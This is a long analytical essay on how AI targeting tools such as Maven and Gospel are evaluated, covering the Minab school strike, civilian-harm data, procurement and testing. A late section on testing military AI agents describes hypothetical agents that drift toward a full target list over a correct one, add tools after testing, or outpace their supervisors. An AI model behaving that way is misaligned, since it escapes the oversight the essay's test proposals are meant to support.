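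The officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation put more weight on how staff used Maven. They told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. If the officials are right, people left a check to software that apparently didn't perform it. That is a different failure from a model misclassifying the school, which nobody has publicly shown happened.

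A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contracts specify.

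The staff and the software together missed an outdated entry, even if Palantir is right about its contractual duties and its software worked as specified. The Pentagon chose the software, trained its users and supplied the data, so it was best placed to discover that some users expected a check nobody had promised.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inaccuracies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but judging how well the checks work also requires knowing how many errors they missed and how many false alarms they raised. In June the Pentagon also introduced an effort that uses AI agents, along the lines of an automated comparison with public sites such as Google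 Maps that passes anomalies to people.

### What each measure would have recorded

By most of the usual measures, the strike on the school would have counted as a success.

| Measure | What it would have recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes of list preparation instead of hours | Good |
| Volume | One of more than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | Good |
| Weapon accuracy | Missiles hit the building at which they were aimed | Good |
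| Detector accuracy | A box around a building, labelled "building" | Correct |
| Agreement with the database | A Guard facility, as listed | Correct |
| Correct identification | A primary school | Wrong |

The row on detector accuracy is hypothetical, since no public account describes a detector being used on the school. The result would depend on the detector's labels. A detector with a label for schools might have recognised the playground, but testers who used MIDB as their answer key would have marked that correct answer as an error.

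The result for the weapon depends on the UN mission being right about the aimpoint. At Lamerd, by contrast, the mission objected to the weapon itself, which it considered too imprecise for the area, whatever the target. Central Command denies striking Lamerd.

A high rate of correct identification can hide a deadly mistake. If the school was the only misidentified target among 1,000, the force identified 99.9 per cent of its targets correctly. Evaluators should therefore report the number of people each mistake killed alongside the rate. They should also score each building separately. If they score the whole compound as one target, "Guard naval base" counts as a correct identification even when the missile was aimed at the school.

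In the week after the strike, the first two stages of assessment covered basic questions, such as whether the missiles had hit and damaged the intended target. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts would normally then review all the available intelligence, but nobody had ordered that review by early July, according to The Jerusalem Post.

One source said the agency's review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the agency's assessment undermined Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. Central Command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned, while other commanders who might have used it were still launching strikes.

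### Tests that could find the next wrong entry

A force should first measure the age of its targeting records, counted from when someone last compared a site's listed use with new evidence. The date of the last review could be misleading, because staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry.

Suppose a share $c$ of listed sites changes use each year. If nobody updates the records, the share that is wrong after $t$ years is

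$$1-(1-c)^t$$

If 0.5 per cent of targets change each year, a list of 1,000 will have about 5 wrong entries after one year, 34 after seven and 95 after 20. The yearly rate is an assumption, but a force could estimate it by rechecking a random sample. It could also bar strikes on any target that has not been checked within a set period.

Checking a random sample of targets is useful for estimating the error rate, but it is a poor way to protect any particular school. A random check of 100 out of 1,000 targets would have had only a one in ten chance of including the Minab school. Every target needs at least a quick check against independent sources before a campaign.

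An exercise without weapons could test this by planting errors, such as schools still listed as barracks, in a target list that staff process at wartime speed. The organisers would record separately how many errors the software and the reviewers catch. In a hypothetical exercise with 50 planted errors, careful reviewers might catch 60 per cent of those they see, while reviewers who trust the software to find mistakes might catch only 20 per cent.

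| Situation | Caught by software | Caught by reviewers | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software check, careful reviewers | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Software check, careful reviewers | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Software check, trusting reviewers | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| No software check, but reviewers expect one | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The last row resembles what officials described at Central Command. The third row shows how Maven's new checks could find half the planted errors and still not reduce the total. Before the exercise, the organisers should also ask staff which checks they believe the software performs, and compare their answers with its specification.

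The organisers could plant remarks as well as targets. An analyst would record in each tool that analysts use that a site has become a clinic, and the organisers would measure how long the information takes to reach the targeting record. At Minab, such information had not reached the record after more than six years.

Software can do a faster check by looking up each target's location in public maps, business listings and school websites, and sending any mismatch to a person. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites. If the software flags nine of them and 5 per cent of the other 990, people would have about 59 cases to examine. At half an hour each, five people could finish in about six hours.

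An enemy could abuse such a check by listing a missile store online as a school, and many real schools do not appear on any map. When records conflict, the force should examine the site more closely, with new imagery where possible, but it should not treat a site as cleared for attack just because no conflict appears. If the force checked the whole database in peacetime, it would have months to investigate conflicting records instead of the last days before a war.

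## Whether tactical results add up to strategic ones

Critics of the Iran war think a fast kill chain and faultless identification don't make a targeting system worth having unless the campaign moves towards its political aim. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that people should judge wars by their political objectives, "not by the number of targets destroyed or sorties flown". If the Pentagon had corrected every targeting record before February 2026, the school in Minab would probably still be standing, but critics would still ask what the strikes on real military targets achieved.

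The idea that military action should serve a political purpose goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who described war as politics by other means. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that without such a purpose, "targets are destroyed because they are targetable". Software could strengthen that habit by making each additional target easier to find. In another essay in the journal, a former director of strategic planning at the US National Security Council calls for a theory of victory, which explains how and why military action will change what the enemy does.

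### From a struck target to a changed decision

A strike serves a political aim only if it destroys something the enemy needs, the loss changes the enemy's behaviour, and the new behaviour is what the attacking government wanted. Any of these steps can fail even when every target is correctly identified.

| Link | What would show that it held | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strike to lost capability | Launchers still working a month later | The enemy repairs or replaces them, or keeps them too deep for the bomb |
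| Lost capability to changed behaviour | Rockets fired each day | The enemy uses what is left more intensively |
| Changed behaviour to political aim | The terms the enemy accepts | The enemy stops firing rockets and attacks shipping instead |

Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers and fires one rocket from each at a town every second day, which makes 50 rockets a day. An opposing force strikes 80 launchers and misidentifies none. The enemy repairs 20 of these and receives 30 new ones, so it has 70. If it now fires each launcher every day, 70 rockets a day land on the town, 20 more than before the campaign.

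Strikes can also have a larger strategic effect than the number of destroyed targets suggests. If a force destroys only ten launchers but frightens the other crews into hiding theirs, the rocket fire may stop.

Engineers can fairly object that victory or defeat is a poor test of targeting software, because a war's outcome has hundreds of causes. A government may use an excellent system in a hopeless campaign, or win despite a bad one. The outcome is a better test of whether a force should keep striking more targets, and the ability to find more targets is not a reason to do so. The objection also applies to people who credit Maven with military success.

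### What American commanders counted in Vietnam

General William Westmoreland, who led US forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, wanted to reach a "crossover point", at which his troops killed enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, could replace them. Units therefore reported a body count after each fight.

Officers inflated the body count because high figures helped their careers, and they could do so because nobody could easily tell a dead guerrilla from a dead farmer. In Operation Speedy Express, a campaign in the Mekong Delta that began in December 1968, the 9th Infantry Division reported almost 10,900 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. An internal Army review later estimated that the operation might have caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general,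 surveyed American generals who had served in Vietnam. Of those who replied, 61 per cent said units often inflated the count, and 2 per cent considered it a valid measure of progress.

The strategy would have failed even if the counts had been honest. Pentagon analysts found that the communists started most of the fights, so they could fight less whenever their losses threatened to exceed what they could replace.

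The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, was a more careful attempt to measure who controlled the countryside. Each month, American district advisers scored more than 12,000 hamlets on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development. Each hamlet received a grade from A, the safest, to E, and those under Viet Cong control received a separate grade. Few advisers spoke Vietnamese, and they could not visit every hamlet they scored. They depended on local officials who wanted good grades, and they knew their own superiors wanted progress. In a later version, advisers answered detailed factual questions and a computer calculated the scores.

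Officials used the grades to claim success. In late 1967 they reported that about two thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in relatively secure areas. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet offensive. They lost tens of thousands of fighters. The offensive was an American victory by body count, but it turned opinion in Washington against further escalation. Later that year the allies picked about 1,000 contested hamlets for a campaign to raise their grades. Planners also came to use the grades to direct air strikes.

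That use of the scores produced unusually good evidence of the bombing's effects. The later formula gave each hamlet a score between 1 and 5, but the computer printed only the nearest whole number. Hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were about equally secure, but the first appeared as a 2 and the second as a 3, and pilots were more likely to bomb the first. In a 2018 article, the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets on either side of these thresholds and found that bombing increased Viet Cong activity and weakened local government. On this evidence, forces that followed the computer's ratings strengthened the enemy in the places they bombed. Much of the bombing was far cruder than a modern missile strike, so the result may not hold for precise strikes on identified launchers.

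### Studies of killing leaders

A force that kills a militant leader may know exactly whom it has killed but not whether his death helped. A 2009 study by the political scientist Jenna Jordan of 298 cases in which states had killed or captured leaders found that this did not generally make a group collapse, and that large, old and religious groups were especially likely to survive. Two studies from 2012 were more favourable to the tactic. Bryan Price's study of 207 terrorist groups found that those that lost a leader ended sooner, though the effect faded as groups aged. Patrick Johnston's study of 118 attempts on insurgent leaders found that governments were more likely to win, and violence fell, when the attempt succeeded.

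The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Jordan and Price asked whether the group survived, while Johnston asked how the war went. They also used different comparisons. A group that is already falling apart may be more likely to lose its leader, which would make the killing look more effective than it was. Johnston reduced this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. His design is probably the best of the three, but his result is an average over many wars. Jordan and Price both give reasons to expect less from killing the leaders of an old, large group such as al-Shabaab, the Islamist movement that American forces have fought in Somalia for almost two decades.

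### A vehicle at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Baghdadi died, and the group named a successor within a week.

Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi links this detection to a vehicle about 300 metres away carrying Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, home from an olive press with two friends. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

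The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results. If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, the commander was wrong about who was in it, and the raid still achieved its purpose. The detection would have counted as a success both in a test of recall and in a mission review that considered only whether Baghdadi was dead.

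### Somalia before and after Maven

The same investigation contains the only public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived in a war. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, published a version titled *Maven's dawn*. It draws on Manson's reporting that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

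| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths reflect the higher number killed per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14 per cent to a little over 20 per cent, but with only 64 strikes in the first group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

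The rules for strikes had also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted Obama-era restrictions. Under the old rules, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Bot Mutiny adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military used private contractors more.

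Strikes began to surge before Maven arrived. According to the Inquirer's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined. Airwars and Amnesty count strikes differently, but perhaps half of the 64 strikes in the "before" group took place under the looser rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules either. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes AI's role in civilian harm almost impossible to establish.

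*Maven's dawn* correctly concludes that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm, which is a fair reply to anyone who claims that it did. But these data could not have shown any modest benefit, because looser rules could have hidden it.

It is also hard to establish who carried out a strike. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, which classed only 14 as "US supported". This differs greatly from Airwars' count, though the UN may have used a narrower category. Official figures are of little help. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had so far acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids, although its own documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 that alleged at least 18.

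It is also unclear whether the first models worked well. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that their detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10. Somalia was probably familiar terrain, because the Maven team had first trained its models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. A Palantir spokesperson told Shabibi that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but that claim is about today's platform, while the Somali data end in 2019 and cover much earlier models.

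The campaign's effect on al-Shabaab looks weak. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) found no clear decline in militant activity as strikes increased. Al Jazeera, summarising The Guardian's investigation, reported that the group's fighters came within 40 kilometres of the capital in 2025 and that some analysts now speak of a strategic stalemate. The strikes may still have kept al-Shabaab from taking the capital, but a count of dead militants cannot show whether they did. Comparing similar districts with and without strikes would be more useful.

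### Target production in Gaza

Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, told Ynet that the military used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 11-day war of May 2021, he said, Israel's Gospel system produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. If the system kept up that rate for all 11 days, it produced 1,100 targets, as many as the military would previously have found in 22 years.

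The Israeli military said it struck about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. In 2014 it struck 5,000 to 6,000 in 51 days. It has not published how many of the later targets came from Gospel, or what share of them mattered to Hamas. Kochavi's figures could mean that a system producing 100 targets a day found important sites that analysts had missed, or that staff accepted sites they would once have considered too minor to bomb.

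By the time a ceasefire took effect in October 2025, Israel had killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and destroyed much of its rocket force. But Hamas, which Israel had set out to destroy, still existed as an organisation and policed parts of Gaza. Israel had also fought a long ground war, so target production alone cannot account for either the military gains or the failure to destroy Hamas.

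### What the strikes on Iran achieved

American forces struck 11,000 targets in Iran in about a month, more than 1,000 of them on the first day. On 8 April General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they had hit more than 450 storage sites for ballistic missiles and 800 for attack drones. "All of these systems are gone," he said, according to NDTV's *'Iran Has Thousands Of Missiles To Continue War': Intel Belies Trump's Claim*. But the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told a House committee that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones.

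Caine may well have been right about the number of sites. But a bomb can hit a storage site after the missiles have left, or bury missiles that crews can later dig out. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that, about a month into the war, American sources said strikes had destroyed a third of Iran's arsenal and had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third. In May The New York Times reported intelligence assessments that Iran retained about 70 per cent of its prewar missiles and 70 per cent of its mobile launchers. *قائد «سنتكوم»: تراجع قدرات إيران الصاروخية أكثر من 90%*, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, adds that Iran had restored 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz to working order.

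These estimates would be nearly consistent if strikes destroyed one third of the missiles and Iran recovered all the rest, which would leave it with 67 per cent. But Iran also fired many missiles during the war, which should have left it with fewer. The prewar total is also uncertain. Sullivan puts it at 2,500 to 6,000 missiles, so 70 per cent could be anywhere from 1,750 to 4,200.

Admiral Cooper, who commanded the campaign, rejected the 70 per cent figures. He told senators that American forces had met all their objectives in less than 40 days and had destroyed 90 per cent of Iran's defence industry, the Azerbaijani site haqqin.az reported. In his account, Iran could no longer mount massed attacks or arm its allies in the region. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk quotes him as saying that the assessment was about "more than numbers", because Iran had also lost commanders and the ability to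 build missiles. This argument is reasonable, since a missile is less dangerous without a crew or orders, and a destroyed factory limits what Iran can do in later years. But the public has no way to check Cooper's own figure of 90 per cent.

People also disagree about whether the war succeeded because they judge it against different aims. Secretary of State Marco Rubio named four: destroy Iran's air force, destroy its navy, severely reduce its capacity to launch missiles, and destroy its missile and drone factories. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* said in October that the war had achieved much of that list, but still called the overall record mixed. The Stimson Center used a longer list, which included a guarantee against Iranian nuclear weapons and, later, the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, and found that the war had achieved far less than the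 administration promised.

All four of Rubio's aims concern capabilities, so American forces could have achieved them all without changing Iran's behaviour. Iran did change its behaviour, but in a way that hurt the United States, closing the strait through which much of the world's oil passes and later charging ships a toll. In *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, Shuker and Milburn (2026) argue that Iran followed a strategy while Washington "pursued a list of targets". Iran had prepared for 20 years, they write, to survive strikes on its leaders by spreading command among many local units.

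The Strait of Hormuz shows that a military can identify targets correctly and still fail to address the most important problem. NDTV, citing CNN, reported that many of Iran's coastal cruise missiles survived because the air campaign had not concentrated on them. Shuker and Milburn write that two officials told NBC News the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. Targeting software ranks targets by the objectives that staff give it. If planners don't expect the enemy to close a strait, the missiles that could close it will rank low, however accurately a detector finds them.

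The fighting resumed after a preliminary peace deal in June. According to Small Wars Journal, the United States first described its strikes of 7 July as a defence of commercial ships, but within three days it wanted to end Iran's threat to itself and its allies. Later that month, *US's Own Reports Find Further Strikes on Iran Are Futile* (Zhang, 2026) described American intelligence findings that more strikes would not help. Homeland Security News Wire reported that by October the war had killed 21 American service members and more than a thousand Iranian civilians, and had used up interceptors that the United States needs elsewhere.

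Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, accepts that strikes from a distance could not force Iran to surrender, especially with its forces dispersed or underground. But in a Foreign Affairs article summarised by the Palestinian newspaper Felesteen, he warns against concluding that air forces are weak because they fail to achieve broad political goals. He argues that they remain decisive against regular armies that try to seize territory. The same targeting software could therefore be valuable against an invasion but add little to a campaign to make a government give in.

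These assessments compare Iran before the war with Iran after it. By all accounts, American forces used Maven throughout the war, so none of them isolates Maven's contribution.

### What a sound comparison would need

The military would first have to record which strikes used AI and what the AI did in each, because software that first detected a vehicle contributed something different from software that paired a known target with a bomb. Analysts would then compare these strikes with similar ones in which staff did not use AI.

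The strikes have to be similar because different rules can reverse the result. In this invented example, commanders adopted AI mostly after the rules became looser, as in Somalia.

| Rules | Strikes without AI that harmed civilians | Strikes with AI that harmed civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Loose | 5 of 20 (25%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All strikes | 13 of 100 (13%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |

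The AI makes strikes safer under either set of rules, even though it appears to make them more dangerous overall. Analysts would also have to compare strikes matched by type of target, weapon, area and time of day. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations that linked civilian casualties both to the rules for authorising strikes and to night attacks.

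To detect a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, such a study would need about 900 strikes with AI and 900 without, by the usual statistical standards. Airwars recorded 217 strikes in Somalia over the four years. The 11,000 targets in Iran would be plenty if staff had handled enough of them without Maven.

Matching individual strikes would still miss any harm that comes from striking more often, so analysts should also compare total harm and total enemy activity across whole areas. When a force introduces software at some bases months before others, it can compare how the areas around the two groups of bases change over the same period. This works only if other changes, such as new rules, affect both groups at the same time.

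Ranked target lists allow a comparison like the one based on rounded hamlet scores. Suppose a headquarters has 400 targets on its list but only enough missiles for the top 300. The targets just above and just below the cut-off should be similar. If rocket fire falls by the same amount around both groups, the strikes just above the cut-off achieved little. The method measures only the value of strikes near the cut-off, but that is what a commander needs to know before paying for the capacity to strike more.

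People who neither chose the targets nor sold the software should assess the results. They would need access to military video and intelligence, witnesses, and hospital records, since each source misses some deaths. Some months later, they should also check whether the enemy has repaired or replaced what it lost. In Somalia, even basic casualty figures have become harder to obtain. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). By 3 December 2026, it had acknowledged 106 strikes for the year.

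## What buyers require and what testers check

A military force can compare strikes planned with and without AI only if the AI software logs what it contributed to each strike. Suppliers will usually build such a log only if the contract requires it. Similarly, if the contract doesn't limit how many lorries a detector may wrongly flag as threats, the buyer has little ground for rejecting one that flags too many.

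American programs mostly move through the steps below, though urgent or experimental ones skip some or do several at once.

| Step | Who measures | What they usually measure | How correct identification could come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Nobody yet; users and the program office choose the measures | Detection rate, speed, number of users | As a limit on misidentification |
| Contract | The supplier, while the buyer accepts or rejects the result | Features, delivery date, score on an acceptance test | As a condition of payment |
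| Developmental test | Government test team and supplier | Precision, recall, behaviour under stress | For type of object, on labelled data |
| Operational test | Independent military testers, with ordinary users | Whether units complete their missions | For identity and status, if the organisers know the truth |
| Fielding | The official who approves use | Remaining risks | As a reason to restrict or refuse use |
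| Monitoring | The operating unit, the supplier or an AI office | Faults, usage, changes in the data | Against evidence of what strikes hit |

No step guarantees a check of correct identification, and later steps tend to repeat an early omission. If the requirement mentions only detection, the supplier will collect images that help with detection, testers will score detection, and the official who approves the system will receive a detection score.

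### What "detect 90% of vehicles" leaves out

Suppose a contract requires a detector to find 90 per cent of the vehicles in a set of test images. Software that draws a box around everything larger than a motorcycle would pass. Software that labels every vehicle a launcher would also pass, because the contract doesn't require it to identify vehicle types. The supplier could also reach 90 per cent using only sunny desert images, since the contract doesn't specify test conditions.

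A requirement that limits misidentification has to be longer. The figures here are invented.

| | "Detect 90% of vehicles" | A limit on misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Any | Towns and woodland, each with and without snow |
| Launchers flagged | Not stated | At least 80% |
| Other vehicles flagged | Not stated | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Results reported separately | None | Ambulances, buses, friendly vehicles |
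| Test images | The supplier's choice | New to the supplier |

A detector that only just met the longer requirement would flag 80 launchers and about ten other vehicles among the 10,000 in the earlier example, a precision of 89 per cent instead of 15. The requirement limits the false positive rate rather than the precision because precision also depends on how many launchers are in the area, which the supplier cannot control.

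The longer requirement is also much more expensive to test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless vehicles, testers must run it on about 3,000 harmless vehicles without a single error. Showing this for each of four sets of conditions takes about 12,000. A detector that flags only one in 2,000 would still fail a 3,000-vehicle test about 78 per cent of the time, because it would make at least one error. Testers can allow a few errors, but only with a larger sample. A buyer who chooses the vague requirement may be unable to afford the better one, but should then say so instead of presenting the detection score as evidence of correct identification.

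A detector's supplier cannot promise much about who a detected vehicle belongs to or whether anyone may attack it. The requirement for the whole platform and the staff who use it should limit errors on those two questions. For example, it could set the share of deliberately planted incorrect records that the platform and staff must catch while handling 80 targets an hour. Such a requirement would also settle who has to check the underlying data, a task that Palantir said after the Minab strike was not its responsibility.

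### Fast contracts and frequent updates

A contract also determines what testers are allowed to see. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how agencies buy AI, and its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) calls on them to collect and apply lessons from past purchases. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, one of the review's six problem areas covers requirements and contract terms, and another covers early testing and continuous evaluation. In one civilian case, the federal disaster agency could not share some of a mapping model's output with partners because it had not obtained the data rights when it awarded the contract.

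A military buyer who made the same mistake might have no right to inspect the training images, run its own tests or keep the images on which the software failed. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of a later GAO report, says the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

In March 2025 Hegseth made a fast-track pathway the preferred route for buying software. He also told buyers to use commercial solicitations and "other transactions", agreements exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, by default. These methods help new companies that cannot get through years of paperwork. But a successful prototype can lead straight to a production contract, so the demonstration that wins the deal may become the main test. The supplier prepares for the demonstration in advance, as the winning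 company in the Air Force's September experiment did when it reformatted the data.

Updates cause problems for staged testing, in which testers examine a fixed version, report on it, and pass it to the next stage. If the supplier delivers a new model every month, the operational testers may receive software that the developmental testers never saw. Repeating the launcher test for each version would take 144,000 labelled vehicles a year. If testers reused the same images, developers would gradually tune the software to them, and the scores would rise faster than real performance.

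A cheaper option would be to test updates on a fixed set of old images, to catch anything they have made worse, and on a small fresh sample from current operations. The contract could also list the changes that require a full retest, such as a new sensor, and let the force return to the previous version if the new one fails.

### What the American guidance asks for

In February 2025 the Pentagon published its first guidebook on the subject, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. It is guidance for government test teams and does not set pass marks. It starts from the premise that testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively, because small changes in input can alter the output sharply and nobody can fully predict where this will happen.

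An aircraft is easier to test than a machine-learning system. Engineers can describe the aircraft's limits as a range of speeds, altitudes and weather, and within those limits its behaviour mostly changes smoothly. They also know from physics where to expect trouble, such as near the speed of sound. They have no equivalent theory for most machine learning, and failures may be scattered throughout the operating range instead of lying at its edges.

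This undermines a standard method called design of experiments, in which testers choose a spread of conditions and estimate performance between them. Suppose a detector recognises 95 per cent of launchers from directly overhead and 95 per cent from the side. Testers might assume a similar score at 45 degrees when it is really 20 per cent. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it suggests adversarial searches, in which testers use each result to choose the next test, to find the conditions where the software fails. A detector with an average false positive rate of 0.1 per cent might still flag every school bus photographed at dusk, and only an adversarial search would be likely to reveal this.

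Developers should also give test teams two documents. A model card describes the model, its intended uses and its known weaknesses, while a data card describes where the training data came from and how developers processed it. If a data card showed that most of a detector's training images came from deserts, testers would know to try it in snow. The department also advises testers to relate the model's scores to mission performance. This is probably the most useful advice for correct identification, but someone still has to decide how to measure mission performance. If the measure is launchers destroyed per day, it will not reflect lorries struck by mistake.

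The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads its adoption of AI, has test frameworks that divide the work into four areas. For the launcher detector, they could lead to these questions:

| Area | Question |
|---|---|
| AI model | How often does the detector flag launchers, and how often other vehicles? |
| Systems integration | Does each flag reach the right map with the correct place and time? |
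| Human-systems integration | How many false flags do reviewers reject at their working pace? |
| Operational test | What does a unit with the software end up striking in realistic conditions? |

A vendor's accuracy score measures only the model's performance. The frameworks are useful because they also require testers to evaluate the reviewers and the unit, where earlier experiments found many of the errors that matter.

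Autonomous weapons face stricter rules. Before formal development, a senior review panel must verify that the design accounts for risk to non-targets and that the planned tests cover realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to interfere. Another review follows before fielding. The directive requiring these reviews covers weapons, so it generally doesn't apply to software that recommends targets to people, even though such software can influence thousands of strikes.

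### Agents that change between tests

The department's guidebook describes testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy", and the Pentagon has since begun to buy systems that are harder to test. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. In the announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

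*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence current test methods can justify. The paper uses "agent" to mean a system that pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions and may choose its own sources, use software tools and remember earlier work. The researchers reviewed 240 documented test practices and found eight assumptions behind them, all of which are less likely to hold for agents. The examples in this table are invented.

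| Assumption | How an agent looking for launchers could break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can set bounds on its behaviour | It reaches its answer by a route that nobody anticipated |
| Testers can specify its inputs | It chooses its own sources during the search |
| Its connections to other software stay fixed | It adds a new tool after the test |
| Its behaviour is repeatable | Two runs on the same data produce different target lists |
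| Test evidence stays current | Its memory has grown since the test |
| Its objective stays the same | Under pressure for targets, it begins to favour a full list over a correct one |
| Results for the parts hold for the whole | Two agents give reasonable answers that conflict when combined |
| People can supervise it | It works faster than its operator can follow |

Unrepeatable behaviour is worse in an agent than in a detector because an agent uses each output as the input to its next step. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and any error spoils the result, it completes a ten-step task correctly about 82 per cent of the time and a 30-step task about 55 per cent. It could do better if it checks its own work, but if it treats an early mistake as fact, it could pass the mistake on to every later step.

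The researchers divide the case for trusting a system into three parts: a claim about how it will behave, the evidence, and an argument for why test evidence applies in the field. They consider the argument the main weakness. A force could run 1,000 tests, record every result honestly and follow its own procedures, yet have little reason to expect the same behaviour from an agent that has since acquired new memories and tools.

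They conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about a whole agentic system, but could support narrower ones if they mature. For example, testers might show that an agent stays within a defined mission, that software limits block it from certain actions, or that its results vary by no more than a stated amount from run to run. Testers could also score all the steps an agent takes to reach an answer. An agent that correctly identified a vehicle as a launcher would then fail if it had read another vehicle's record.

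Richard and colleagues think officials have to keep deciding whether to field an agent, because some evidence can only come from use. Each piece of evidence would have an expiry condition, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. In the launcher example, an approval might lapse when the agent gains a new data source, unless testers have repeated the relevant tests.

The paper reviews methods and does not measure how often any military agent goes wrong. It draws on documented practices, so secret test programs may be better than it suggests. It leaves out classical machine learning, which includes most image detectors, so its conclusions apply much more to Agent Network than to models that detect vehicles in images. It also identifies human supervision as a problem but does not assess how to test it.

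### Who is left to do the checking

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether their weapons worked. The services run most of the tests, while the office approves the test plans for major programs and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its former size, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

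An independent tester is supposed to repeat some of others' work, just as a second reviewer of a target is useful because she looks again, though some of the duplication may well have been wasteful. Dollar savings do not show how many serious defects the office finds or how long it takes to approve test plans, so a fair assessment would compare both measures before and after the cuts.

The AI office also has staffing problems. In August 2025 the Pentagon had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary of defence. Some analysts warned that this could bury its work. Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let the office work "much more quickly".

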